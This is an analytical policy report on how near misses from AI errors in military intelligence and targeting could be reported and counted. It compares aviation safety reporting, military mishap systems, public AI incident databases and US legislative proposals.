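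The main incentive to report is limited immunity. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude can file a report within ten days and keep a stamped strip from the form as proof. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspension. Immunity does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or events that reveal incompetence, and it applies only to people with no FAA violation in the previous five years. Pilots therefore have a reason to admit honest mistakes promptly, but less reason to report hazards that involved no violation.

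Two analysts, who are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen each report within five working days. They group reports of the same event, select those that deserve fuller study and code them in standard terms. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clarify a detail. NASA then removes everything that could identify the reporter, destroys the original and puts the coded version in a public database.

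When a report describes a fixable hazard, NASA sends an alert to the organisation responsible. In 2023, after one such alert, the FAA found that a published chart and the controllers' own chart gave different directions for the same holding pattern, and arranged a correction. The outdated target record at Minab was a similar fault, but the analyst's note about it went into an unconnected system.

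NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023. General Aviation News' *More than 100,000 NASA reports expected to be filed in 2023* (2023) gives a figure of about 243 alerts for that year, or roughly one for every 440 reports. By April 2026 NASA was receiving more than 10,000 reports a month and had collected over 2.3 million in total.

### Why the counts are not rates

The number of reports depends on how much people fly, how often something goes wrong per flight, and how likely someone is to report it. ASRS records only the product of the three, so nobody can tell from its report counts alone whether flying has become more dangerous. It received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, about 22 times as many. Between 2019 and 2020 reports fell by 39 per cent because the pandemic grounded much of the fleet.

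NASA warns in *ASRS Database Online* that it does not verify the reports. Analysts select only some of them for the public database, so even the proportions of different errors there may not match those in actual flights.

Smaller programmes also struggle to tell whether a change in the number of reports reflects a change in safety or in people's willingness to report. The *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) from ACSF, a charter-aviation safety foundation, describes a fall from 210 reports in January to 146 in June across 292 members. It suggests milder weather and better training as reasons, but also that members may have been reporting a smaller share of events. As'ad, who works on patient safety at a Saudi hospital group, finds that health-care managers likewise cannot tell whether a rise in near-miss reports means that care is worse or that staff are reporting more openly.

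Researchers can estimate the reporting probability for some events. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* cites a study estimating that 91 per cent of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft were reported to the FAA. A bird strike often leaves a dent or remains, and at least ten sources besides the FAA's main channel contribute reports, so a strike missing from one source may appear in another. When an analyst deletes a false sentence from a draft, no such trace remains unless the software keeps a log.

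### What the armed services collect

The US armed services run their own reporting systems. In 2025 the research organisation CNA reviewed them for the Pentagon's force safety office, which wanted to know how the services handled near misses and what they could learn from others. The review, *Maximizing Mishap Prevention Through Effective Near-Miss Reporting* (Nana, Schleeter and colleagues, 2025), compared the data elements that military and civilian systems record. CNA also spoke to six experts from the services and 13 from health care, retail, transport and warehousing, food services and construction.

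These experts knew of six service systems: the Army's and Air Force's general safety databases, an Air Force programme for aircrew reports, and separate systems for bird strikes and flight hazards, for parachute-drop malfunctions, and for Navy cranes. All six grew out of physical operations. A crane operator whose load slips knows roughly what went wrong, but someone reading a flawed intelligence report may not realise that anything is wrong with it.

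The choice of data elements matters because each one takes time to fill in. According to the U.S. Navy, a newer Navy and Marine Corps system, built on the Air Force's, has about 137 minimum data elements that the Pentagon requires. The OECD template for AI incidents has 29 fields. A long form may be reasonable after a crash, when investigators have months. But ISHN's *Overcoming resistance to near-miss reporting*, a trade article, lists complicated forms, fear of punishment and peer pressure among the reasons workers don't report near misses. Crane, Sloane and colleagues found similar barriers in doctors' practices, where staff also doubted that a report would change anything.

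The services have found it hard to agree on common data. GAO (2018) recommended that the Pentagon take interim steps to standardise the data the safety centres collect about aviation accidents, but common standards followed only in April 2024. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of GAO's findings, the centres and the Secretary of Defense's office had also failed to agree on how to report human factors. For an AI error, human factors data would cover who relied on the output and why.

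Near misses also get less attention than accidents. A member of the Army's safety centre admitted in Army Aviation that the centre routinely shared lessons from the most serious accidents but not from less serious events. He thought units under-reported those events, but gave no count.

The services grade accidents, which they call mishaps, by injury and cost. Under thresholds that took effect in October 2019, a Class A mishap involves a death, a permanent total disability, a destroyed crewed aircraft or at least $2.5 million in damage. Class B starts at $600,000, Class C at $60,000 and Class D at $25,000, and lesser injuries can also place a mishap in Class B or C. The Chinese ship incident caused no injury or damage, so it would fall below every class, but a crane that dropped a $30,000 generator would qualify for Class D. A scale for decision support errors would need to measure how far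 the error progressed, such as whether forces moved.

After a serious mishap, the services usually keep the safety investigation separate from the legal one. A safety board looks for causes to prevent similar mishaps. It can promise witnesses confidentiality, and commanders may not use statements given under that promise, or the board's deliberations, to punish anyone. The legal investigation gathers its own evidence for discipline, claims and the public. Both can use factual material such as flight-recorder data.

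Admiral Fogarty's inquiry into the Vincennes combined the safety and legal investigations, so its witnesses had to explain an error to the man who would judge whether they had been negligent. When the two investigations are separate, however, the most candid account of a mishap stays inside the service, and outsiders must rely on the legal report.

### Reporting an AI error in a classified report

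Suppose an analyst at a military headquarters notices that a week-old report on a missile test puts the launch on the wrong side of a border. She traces the error to a chatbot's summary that a colleague pasted in, and no source document supports the location it gives. Three commands have received the report, but no forces have moved. Several design choices in the reporting system determine whether anyone else learns of the error.

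In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) recommend combining mandatory reports from organisations, voluntary reports from individuals and reports from the public. They point to American health care, where reliance on voluntary reporting produced incomplete data that nobody could compare. The public is not allowed to see the analyst's work, so only the first two kinds of report apply here. Mandatory reporting works best when someone can notice a failure to report. The headquarters could enforce it for errors in documents it has already distributed, because each correction would leave a record, but not for errors that analysts quietly delete from drafts, where voluntary reporting makes more sense.

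A workable rule might require a report whenever an AI error enters a document that leaves the unit. This would catch the error at the formal report, the second of the six steps towards conflict, while it is still easy to correct. A reporting threshold based on harm would exclude her case, and one that covered every false sentence would produce more reports than staff could read.

In a confidential system, the operator knows who filed the report but tells nobody else, while in an anonymous one, even the operator doesn't know. *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps* (2000) compared twelve near-miss systems outside medicine and found that ten were confidential and two were anonymous. Confidentiality is also the better choice for AI-enabled military decision support, because someone will need to ask the analyst who filed the report which documents she checked. But removing her name may not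 protect her if only four people had access to the subject, so the operator would also have to make the date, place and topic less specific before sharing the report.

Extending NASA's practice of destroying originals to the chatbot's logs would be a mistake, because nobody could then reconstruct the AI's answer. The operator could delete the analyst's details and ask the headquarters to preserve the logs separately. But those logs would identify her colleague, who made the mistake and didn't report it. The FAA's waiver protects only the person who reports, so a unit that copied it exactly would encourage analysts to report their own mistakes but might make them reluctant to report each other's.

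Near-miss reports could go to the user's commander or the office that bought the chatbot, but both have reputations to protect. An inspector general is more independent but exists partly to find wrongdoing. A House bill would treat such reports as protected disclosures, which would protect the person reporting from retaliation but not give them immunity for an honest mistake. The nearest equivalent to NASA's role in aviation reporting would be a small office of cleared analysts and engineers with no power over careers. A service safety centre could host it, though it would have to hire people who understand intelligence work.

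**Follow-up.** The three commands need a correction within hours, without waiting for an inquiry into the cause. The operator can later send a wider alert that describes the fault without revealing the secret, for example that a certain model version confuses launch sites with impact areas when it summarises several reports together. The analyst should hear what happened to her report, since people who see no result have little reason to file another.

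*Designing Incident Reporting Systems* warns that one system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because people are less candid when they might be punished. Several channels can coexist, and the FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of employees. The risk for an armed force is that no channel handles an error, because the safety office treats it as an intelligence matter and the intelligence staff treat it as a software fault.

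### The fixed-ratio assumption

People who collect near-miss reports often hope to predict disasters from them. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance official, who wrote in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that a typical group of 330 similar accidents contained 300 without injury, 29 with minor injuries and one with a major injury. Safety trainers drew these numbers as a triangle. If the proportions were fixed, an armed force could count the errors it caught, divide by 300 and estimate how many serious ones to expect.

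The published ratios vary too much for this:

| Source | Events without injury or harm | Compared with one |
|---|---|---|
| Heinrich, 1931 | 300 | Major injury |
| Frank Bird, 1969 | 600, excluding those with property damage | Serious injury |
| British safety regulator, 1993, according to ISHN | 189 | Injury with more than three days off work |
| Institute of Medicine's *Patient Safety* (2004) | 7 to 100 | Adverse event in health care |

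The categories differ, so the figures do not strictly contradict one another. But the range for health care alone implies between one and 14 harmful events for every 100 near misses. Williamsen notes in *Near-Miss Reporting* (2013) that safety professionals have long doubted the statistical validity of such ratios. Fred Manuele, the best-known critic of Heinrich's ratio, objected that nobody can re-examine it because the original accident files have not survived.

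A ratio also depends on the kind of event. For each death, there are many more harmless falls from kerbs than from roofs. NORAD's records suggest that the ratio can change even within one organisation. In 1978 there were 35 conferences on possible threats for each threat assessment conference, and in 1980 there were about 75. From 1981 to 1983 there were 659 conferences on possible threats and no threat assessment conferences. These were meetings, not accidents, but a forecast for the next five years based on the 1978 ratio would have been badly wrong.

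Even without a fixed ratio between near misses and disasters, near misses can still be useful if the two share causes. The Department of Defense (2023) assumes that they often do, and tells investigators to analyse near misses as rigorously as severe mishaps. Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf (2004) found some support for this assumption when they compared British railway events that ended in injury, in damage or in neither. The three groups differed significantly in the proportions of only three of 21 types of cause.

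The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers, shows that a low rate of minor incidents does not always mean a low risk of serious ones. The refinery's low rate of personal injuries had reassured managers, but slips and falls were a poor guide to the safety of the equipment that exploded. A headquarters could make the same mistake if it counted misspelt names in AI summaries, which are common and easy to catch, and took a decline as evidence that the software now invents fewer cargoes. It would do better to track errors that could have led it to move forces, however few there are, and investigate the causes of each one.

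### Whether near misses make people careful

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested whether a narrow escape frightens people into changing their habits. In one experiment, participants who included NASA staff and students judged a fictional manager who had cut corners before the launch of an uncrewed spacecraft. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or ran into trouble and survived by luck. Participants rated the manager about as well after a lucky escape as after a success, and lower after a failure.

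In another experiment, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and chose whether to drive on in a dust storm or stop. All knew the probability that driving would damage the rover. Those who had learnt that it had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive. The same probability apparently felt less dangerous to them, although they had no reason to think it had fallen.

A later study by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin (2012) qualifies this. It gave participants scenarios about hurricanes and deepwater oil drilling. When a near miss looked like a disaster that had not happened, participants took more risk afterwards. When the description stressed that disaster had almost happened, the effect weakened or reversed, and participants took more precautions.

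If nobody knows how often a tool fails, a long run of correct answers is evidence that it fails rarely, so it can be rational to take comfort from survival. This reasoning doesn't apply to the rover experiment, because participants knew the odds, but chatbot users generally don't. They can reasonably trust a chatbot more after 1,000 verified answers, but they should not trust it more after somebody catches a false answer by chance, because that event is evidence of an error and gives no reason to trust the checks.

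The experiments suggest that the wording of a near-miss report matters, although they used invented scenarios and an officer whose career is at stake might behave differently. In the Chinese ship case, readers may conclude that the system worked if they read that "officials halted the operation before boarding", but may ask why if they read that "aircraft were already in the air". "Almost started a war" was an overstatement, yet it may have made people more careful than a measured phrase would have. Report writers can avoid both complacency and exaggeration by recording whether the check that caught the error was required and what the next barrier would have been.

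### What transfers poorly

Pilots and controllers usually know when they have had a near miss, because two aircraft have come too close or an altimeter shows the wrong height. Ships' crews usually know too. When USS Harpers Ferry and USS Momsen nearly collided in San Diego Bay in November 2022, harbour cameras and navigation systems recorded the event, and a U.S. Navy inquiry could use those records. An analyst who reads a fluent but false sentence about a cargo may have no such signal. People cannot report errors they have not noticed, so even a reporting system that offered immunity and had everyone's trust would miss many of them.

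Secrecy limits the benefit of the reports that are filed. NASA sends a monthly newsletter to more than 33,000 email subscribers, and anyone can search its database. A report on a classified chatbot might reach only people with clearance for its subject, even though analysts elsewhere use the same model. This would repeat the failure of 1974, when one airline knew about the hazard on the approach to Dulles and another did not. An alert that described the model's fault but left out the intelligence subject could reach more people, though a security officer will often have grounds to keep even that alert secret.

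Many AI errors also look like ordinary bad analysis. A pilot can compare the aircraft's actual altitude with the assigned one, but intelligence analysts work from incomplete information, and a careful judgement can turn out wrong even if no one made a mistake. If a report overstates an enemy's readiness, the cause may be the chatbot, the analyst's assumptions or a deceptive source. A reporting system limited to "AI errors" would therefore collect whatever analysts happened to blame on the software. It could instead collect statements that no cited document supports, which a second reader can check without first deciding who or what was at fault.

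Airlines also analyse flight-recorder data for events such as unstable approaches, whether or not pilots report them. Dixon and Frase similarly suggest automated data collection for AI incidents. An armed force could draw a random sample of AI-assisted reports each month and have someone compare them with their sources. This would find errors that nobody had noticed, and the force would know how many reports it had checked. The sample would probably miss the rarest and most dangerous errors, so the force would still depend on people to report those.

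## Public AI incident databases

Armed forces publish few of the safety reports they collect, so outsiders who want to count AI failures usually start with public databases. Dixon and Frase name several, including the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC). All three rely mostly on press reports, and very few of their thousands of entries describe an error in military decision support.

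### How an entry arises

The Responsible AI Collaborative, an American non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or other public document, and an editor decides whether it describes a new event. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to ask whether the same harm would probably have happened without the AI system. Editors check that the documents support the entry, but they do not investigate whether the documents are true.

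The OECD runs its AI incident monitor almost entirely with software. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. They also classify each article separately, and each event gets the most common label among its articles. The OECD does not verify the stories.

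AIAAIC is a public spreadsheet started in 2019. It covers controversies as well as incidents, so a dispute over a military contract can qualify even if the software has never failed.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of entries | Submissions and editors' own searches | Automated scan of world news | News reports and submissions |
| Who checks them | Human editors | Language models | Human editors |
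| Treatment of duplicates | Editors add new documents to the existing entry | A language model compares each event with the ten most similar ones | Editors collect the sources on a case in one row |
| Main fields | Date, summary, developer, deployer, harmed or nearly harmed parties, systems | Country, industry, harm type, severity, autonomy level, task | Country, sector, developer, deployer, system, purpose |

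The OECD's incident monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become separate entries. Important facts about military errors often come out months later, so the monitor may count one strike several times.

The databases also classify near misses differently. The AI Incident Database counts them as incidents, while the OECD's definitions class them as hazards. Atherton and McGregor count an event as a near miss only if something outside the AI system prevented the harm. The event qualifies if a nearby worker switches off a robot, but usually not if the robot shuts itself down.

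This rule is hard to apply to a military headquarters, because Atherton and McGregor define an AI system broadly enough to include its operators and workflow. If the recheck that stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship was routine, a strict editor could call it a built-in safeguard and leave the event out. The guide also normally excludes false output that someone catches in a private draft, so the database will miss most errors that analysts catch in their own checks.

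### Counting the military entries

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the titles of 148 entries that the AI Incident Database added from May to July 2026. It sorts them into ten themes, none of them military, but six titles name an armed force, a war or a military strike.

OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (2025) has an industry label for "Government, security, and defence". In a copy from 18 September 2026, seven of the first 16 entries carried this label. Five of the seven were military. The other two concerned an Argentine teenager's plan to attack a school and US Border Patrol's use of financial data to pick people for police stops.

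| Subject of the military entries | AI Incident Database, 148 titles | OECD monitor, first 16 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Error or misuse in an armed force's decision support | 1 | 0 |
| Accident with a weapon or vehicle | 1 | 0 |
| False or disputed information about a war | 4 | 0 |
| Hostile groups' use of a commercial chatbot | 0 | 2 |
| Plans, purchases and speeches | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | **6** | **5** |

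The only decision support entry is number 1492, on the Minab school strike. The two OECD entries on hostile groups describe misuse of Anthropic's Claude. They are dated a day apart and seem to come from the same company report.

The OECD column is only a rough guide to the whole monitor. It has 16 entries spanning 16 days, while the OECD gives averages of both 10 and 30 new entries a day, so the front list evidently shows a selection. The monitor's total is about 17,048 incidents and hazards in this copy, but about 17,629 in another OECD copy that also opens in mid-September. Anyone who publishes a count should therefore give the date and the exact search.

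Searching by organisation gives a different result. In a copy dated 2 November 2026, the AI Incident Database's *United States military* page listed two incidents with the US military as deployer, number 1492 and number 1701, which concerned the Chinese ship. It did not list *U.S. Navy Unmanned Vessel Reportedly Capsized Support Boat After Receiving Inadvertent Command*, presumably because editors had tagged the Navy separately. A broader tag, *National security stakeholders*, brings in too much, including cyber-espionage and chatbots that users tricked into giving weapons advice.

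These searches find three decision support entries, including entry 672, on Israel's Lavender and a related system called The Gospel. Other search terms might find a few more. The database's numbering had reached 1814 by 11 November. A search of AIAAIC for defence cases would return both failures and contract disputes, so its total would not be comparable.

### The quality of entries 1701 and 1492

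Entry 1701 dates the ship incident to 18 September 2026, the day CNN published its story, although the editors' summary places it in the spring. Atherton and McGregor allow the publication date only as a last resort. Nobody has published the exact day of the incident, so the editors may have followed this rule, but a researcher who plots entries by month will place the near miss three to six months late. The Lavender entry is likewise dated 3 April 2024, when +972 Magazine published its investigation, although the Israeli army had been using the system since the previous October.

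Entry 1701 lists one report. This fairly reflects the evidence, because other outlets added little to CNN's account and the guide advises editors to avoid rewrites that contain no new reporting.

The number of reports can also make a case look better supported than it is. The AI Incident Database's *Lavender* page lists nine reports for entry 672. According to that list, at least one is a news item about the +972 investigation, and another is the military's denial, published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). Including the denial alongside the allegations is useful, but not all nine reports independently confirm the allegations.

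The ship entry lists China's government and the ship's crew in the field for "harmed or nearly harmed" parties. Because this field does not separate harm from near harm, a search for incidents that harmed China would return this entry, even though nothing happened to the ship.

Entry 1492 gives the correct date for the Minab strike, but its editors tagged Anthropic as a developer and Claude as an implicated system. Nobody has shown that Claude helped select the school as a target. It is also doubtful that the strike passes the guide's test, since outdated intelligence might have led to it without any AI.

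Leaving Minab out would be worse, because readers would lose a link to the evidence on one of the most serious allegations against military AI. The editors also hedge the title with "purportedly" and "reportedly", but a researcher counting incidents that involve Claude would include this one without those qualifiers.

The OECD's treatment of the strike is less careful. *US Military AI Use Causes Civilian Casualties and Raises Global Security Risks* (2026) is dated two months after the strike and combines it with a story about software for detecting sea mines. Its AI-written summary attributes more than 160 deaths to an "AI-enabled target recognition error", but the published evidence points more strongly to an old database record that nobody had corrected.

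### Announcements that count as hazards

OECD's *German Army Plans AI Integration for Faster Battlefield Decisions* records an announcement. Lieutenant General Christian Freuding wanted AI tools to analyse battlefield data and advise commanders, with people still overseeing decisions. Nothing had gone wrong, but the OECD's software labelled the plan a hazard because the tools could plausibly cause harm if they malfunctioned or someone misused them in wartime.

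If a database counts every plan to acquire military equipment as a hazard, the number of hazards will rise whenever an army discusses its plans more often in interviews, and a country that announces its purchases will seem more dangerous than one that hides them. The AI Incident Database avoids this by requiring an event. For example, its editors did not count a Chinese AI "prosecutor" as an incident because it had not yet harmed anyone.

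The OECD's labels can also be inconsistent. The OECD entry *UK Navy to Deploy AI-Powered System for Underwater Surveillance* covers the announcement of an underwater drone that listens for submarines. Of the first 24 articles in the entry, the software classified 20 as describing a hazard, three as describing an incident and one as background information, though none reported any harm. The majority rule produced a defensible label, "hazard", because many outlets covered the story. If only the two Bosnian outlets whose articles were labelled "incident" had reported it, the monitor would have recorded the planned drone as an incident.

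Selecting only incidents would exclude the announcements, but it would also exclude near misses like the halted boarding. The monitor needs a separate label for near misses before anyone can use it to study escalation.

### Where the counts are biased

Reporters need access to people who know about an error. Four sources told CNN about the Chinese ship, and six Israeli officers described Lavender. Such stories are much harder to report from countries where officers risk prison for speaking to journalists. None of the entries counted above describes a decision support error by Chinese or Russian forces, although China appears in the OECD list because of its plans for humanoid military robots. Atherton and McGregor warn that a lack of records is not evidence that a country has had no incidents.

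English-language stories are likely to be overrepresented. The AI Incident Database began partly with Google searches in which a research assistant opened promising links from the first three pages of results. The OECD monitor covers more languages, and its entry on the British drone includes Croatian and Ukrainian articles, but its software still has to find each story and classify it correctly.

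Editors' interests also affect the totals. Of the 148 titles in Atherton's roundup, thirteen mention Kosovo and one is about military decision support. Atherton explains that reports of fake election videos led him to search Kosovo's local press and work backwards. An editor who spent the same effort on military inquiries and court records might find more cases there. The number of new entries rose from 101 in an earlier three-month *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) to 148 for May to July 2026, but some of that increase probably reflects extra research.

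Famous tools attract more coverage. The OECD monitor retrieves only news tagged with AI topics, so an error in an obscure targeting program may never enter the database if the journalist doesn't mention AI. Claude, by contrast, appeared in four entries on closely related news in less than four weeks. The first, *US Military Uses Anthropic's Claude AI in Venezuela Attack* (OECD, 2026), dated 23 February, also included an unrelated story about Chinese companies copying the model. The other three were *US Military Uses Anthropic AI in Iran Strike Amid Ban* (OECD, 2026), *Pentagon and Anthropic Clash Over Military Use of AI Models* (OECD, 2026) and *Military Use of AI Sparks International Concerns and Ethical Disputes* (OECD, 2026). A chart of military entries would suggest a sudden rise in risk, although much of the news was about a contract dispute.

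The monitor's developers partly correct for such surges by dividing the number of AI incidents by the number of AI-related news events. *AI incidents analysis and trends* reports that the number of incidents is rising while this proportion remains stable. The correction accounts for growth in AI journalism but not for growth in AI use. If analysts doubled their use of chatbots and made twice as many errors, none of which became public, the proportion would not change.

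### What the databases can and cannot answer

The databases are good for finding precedents. An officer designing a test for an intelligence chatbot could start with entry 1701 and check whether the chatbot misreads cargo manifests. A historian could use the AI Incident Database to find the allegations and denials about Lavender in one place. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* uses the OECD monitor to show how press attention shifts, grouping the stories into 14 themes.

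Public AI incident databases cannot show which armed force or tool is safer. Suppose one force makes ten serious errors and journalists discover five, while a more secretive force makes 100 and journalists discover one. The force with fewer errors would have five times as many entries. As with NASA's aviation reports, a fair comparison would require knowing how likely each force's errors are to be reported and how much each force uses the tools.

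Agreement between databases is also weak evidence, because they often draw on the same articles. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses language models to reclassify entries from the AI Incident Database. Reclassification may make the entries easier to compare, but it does not add events and cannot recover facts that the original reports left out, such as why someone rechecked the intelligence on the ship.

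### Fields for a military entry

A few extra fields would make the existing entries much more useful for studying escalation. The table maps these fields to the minimum record (event, system, human role, barrier and exposure) and lists values for them taken from published accounts.

| Proposed field | Item in the minimum record | Entry 1701: Chinese ship | Entry 1492: Minab school |
|---|---|---|---|
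| Event date and its precision | Event | Spring 2026; day not public | 28 February 2026; exact |
| Outcome | Event | Near miss | Deaths; classification depends on AI's role |
| Furthest step reached | Event | Movement of forces | Contact |
| Software's task | System | Summarising intelligence | Listing targets |
| Product and version | System | Not public | Maven Smart System; version not public |
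| People who relied on the output | Human role | Analyst, then commanders | Targeting staff |
| Barrier that held | Barrier | Review shortly before boarding | None |
| Amount of use | Exposure | Not public | Over 1,000 targets hit in 24 hours; number handled by Maven not public |
| Evidence for AI's contribution | Attribution, added to the minimum | Unnamed officials; no public dispute | Disputed |

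A field for the software's task would let users separate decision-support incidents from those involving drones or propaganda without reading every summary. The OECD's closest existing filter, an autonomy level called "No-action autonomy (human support)", is too broad. Four of the 16 entries in the September list were assigned that level, including one about a romance scam in Taiwan.

Airwars' *Israel and Gaza (from 2023)* is a useful model for recording evidence in this field because it separately records the status of the strike, the status of the civilian harm and the assessment of who was responsible. A military AI entry could similarly record with confidence that a strike killed civilians while marking the software's role as disputed.

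Incident records should include "Not public" as an explicit value. Atherton and McGregor discourage tags such as "Unknown" because they distort counts of the companies and systems involved. That is sensible for a list of developers, but a blank field could mean either that the armed force kept the answer secret or that the editor never looked. A separate status field would show which, without distorting the counts.

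Editors could fill in most of these fields from articles they already hold. Exposure is the hardest, because journalists rarely learn how often a unit uses a tool. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) suggests keeping a database of AI systems before any incident occurs. To calculate error rates for military tools, such a database would need regular usage figures, which only the armed forces could supply.

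## Government rules and bills on reporting military AI incidents

In November 2023 the Pentagon said it was building its own database of AI failures. It had released a responsible AI toolkit with about 70 items, including an AI Incident Repository that would hold "AI incidents and failures for review", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon developing repository to document when AI goes wrong*. Staff could not open the repository yet, so the toolkit linked them to the public AI Incident Database in the meantime.

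The repository's stated aim was to improve future development, which suggests a reference library for engineers. DefenseScoop's account mentions no duty to contribute. Even if the department finished the repository, it apparently did not become a general reporting system. In June 2026 the law firm Wiley wrote in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* that no federal programme comprehensively monitored AI incidents.

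### Rules already in force

The Pentagon's best-known rule on AI is Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomy in weapon systems. The current version dates from January 2023. It requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development starts and again before forces use them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent. Congress requires the department to report to it on approvals and waivers.

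A waiver report shows that a weapon did not go through its review, which is at most a hazard, but would not show that the weapon later hit the wrong target. The directive also applies only to weapons, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that summarises cargo manifests, and it probably doesn't cover targeting software that only lists sites for people to approve.

In October 2024, the Biden administration issued a broader framework for AI in national security. It told agencies to keep a list of "high-impact" uses, assess their risks and monitor them. A use could qualify if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that created significant risks to national security. The chatbot's claim about the Chinese ship would arguably have met that test. In January 2025, however, President Trump ordered officials to review AI policies made under Biden's main AI order and to revise or drop those that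 hindered American AI leadership. It is uncertain how much of the framework still binds the Pentagon.

The services' mishap rules also remain in force, but their classes leave out a near miss that damages nothing.

### The House's reporting programme

The most detailed proposal is section 1501 of the House's defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027. The annual authorisation act sets much of the Pentagon's policy. The cyber subcommittee's text, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, dates from May 2026. It would create one programme for the whole department to collect and act on reports of "covered AI incidents". An event qualifies if an AI system does any of the following:

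- causes unintended operational, safety or security harm;
- operates outside its approved safety, legal or mission guardrails;
- materially degrades performance or reliability, in real use or in a realistic test;
- operates in a way that could foreseeably have led to significant unintended harm.

The last part covers near misses. Only this part uses the word "significant", so the text, read literally, would make a trivial harm reportable but not a trivial near miss. A separate category, "covered AI vulnerabilities", includes exploitable weaknesses and systemic issues that could affect a mission or create a safety risk, which roughly matches the concept of a hazard.

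A single official would receive the reports and decide whether each needs a response locally, from one programme, or across the department. For example, a chatbot that misreads one unit's abbreviations might need only a local fix, but if the same chatbot invents cargoes on a platform that a million people use, the response would have to cover the whole department.

For department-wide cases, the official must require a written plan of correction and have someone confirm that its mitigation measures are in place before the system can stay in operational use. This is the strongest provision in the section, but it gives officials a reason to choose a lower level, because the top one could take a popular tool out of service. The confirmation requirement covers mitigation measures "if any", so a plan without any would leave nothing to confirm.

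The levels describe how widely a fix must apply, not how serious the event was. If one poorly trained analyst caused the ship error, retraining that person would be a local response, even though armed personnel had been preparing to board.

The programme must include a way to get timely access to logs, system data and model information. This would help an investigator who wanted the analyst's prompt and the chatbot's original answer. But the section does not require anyone to keep the logs for a set period.

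**Protection for reporters.** Service members, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors could report in good faith through a protected channel. The department could not punish them "on the basis of that report alone". The word "alone" means a commander could still discipline an analyst for the mistake described in the report if other evidence of it existed. The text also requires the programme to "emphasize non-punitive reporting", so the Pentagon could write more protective rules, but it would not have to.

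The section says the Secretary of Defense must require "prompt" reporting but sets no deadline in hours or days. It also sets no date for the programme to open. Wiley adds that it is unclear exactly who would have to report and who would only be allowed to.

### What Congress would learn each year

From 2027 to 2031, the Pentagon would send Congress an annual report giving the number of incidents and vulnerabilities reported, how officials categorised them, and the main trends. The report must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The section does not order the Pentagon to publish it, but an unclassified document is much easier for a committee to release.

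These would be the first regular official counts of AI failures in the American armed forces and a large improvement on newspaper stories, but they would still be hard to use for estimating escalation risk. If the 2028 report listed 400 incidents, 15 of which needed a department-wide response, a reader could not tell how many of the 400 had caused harm, how many were near misses, or whether any had led to the movement of forces. The report also would not have to include exposure, meaning how much the systems were used.

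Section 1512 of the same bill could help with this. It would require a registry of the version history and performance of AI systems on the department's shared platforms. If the registry also counted queries, the Pentagon could calculate incidents per query for each version. But the section is mainly meant to get new models onto those platforms within 30 days of their public release, and the measurements it requires concern how long approval takes.

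### Software that influences the use of force

Section 1513 would address the gap in Directive 3000.09 by requiring the department to update its policies within a year to cover both autonomous weapons and AI systems "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. The examples include operational planning, target development and weaponeering (choosing the munition and how to use it against a target).

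The new policies would have to set rules for approval, testing, training, human intervention and the ability to trace what a system did. Every six months until the end of 2032, the department would report to Congress which systems it had reviewed and whether it had approved, restricted or suspended them. A suspension would be a clue that something had gone wrong, but the section does not require the department to report what led to it.

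Maven, the software that listed the Minab school among its recommended targets, would clearly fall under section 1513. A general chatbot is a harder case because of the word "intended". Its supplier and the office that bought it may have intended it for drafting and summarising, and that intent would not change if an analyst used it for a report that led to forces being sent to sea. The policy would cover such cases more reliably if coverage depended on how staff actually use a system.

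### Whether the House text will become law

The committee approved the bill 44 to 12 on 4 June, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The full House passed it on 22 July, mostly along party lines. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* includes the AI incident programme in its account of the passed bill and describes it in much the same terms as the May text, though individual clauses may have changed.

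The Senate had failed to open debate on its own version a week earlier. Democrats blocked it over two issues unrelated to incident reporting, the military action against Iran and the size of the budget. By late November the two chambers were still negotiating a final text (Huber, 2026, *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?*).

There is some reason to expect the annual report to survive. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026), a July comparison of the two versions, found that the Senate's bill contained "plenty of reporting requirements" of its own, while the House favoured industry and innovation. A reporting programme from the House may therefore face little opposition in principle. But negotiators often trim such provisions, and losing the near-miss part of the definition would matter most here.

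### The Senate bills on contractors

Two other bills would require the companies that supply the models to report. In June 2026 Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*. It would require suppliers of frontier models to report several kinds of event to the Pentagon. Under the bill, frontier models are large general-purpose models that the Secretary designates as significant for national security.

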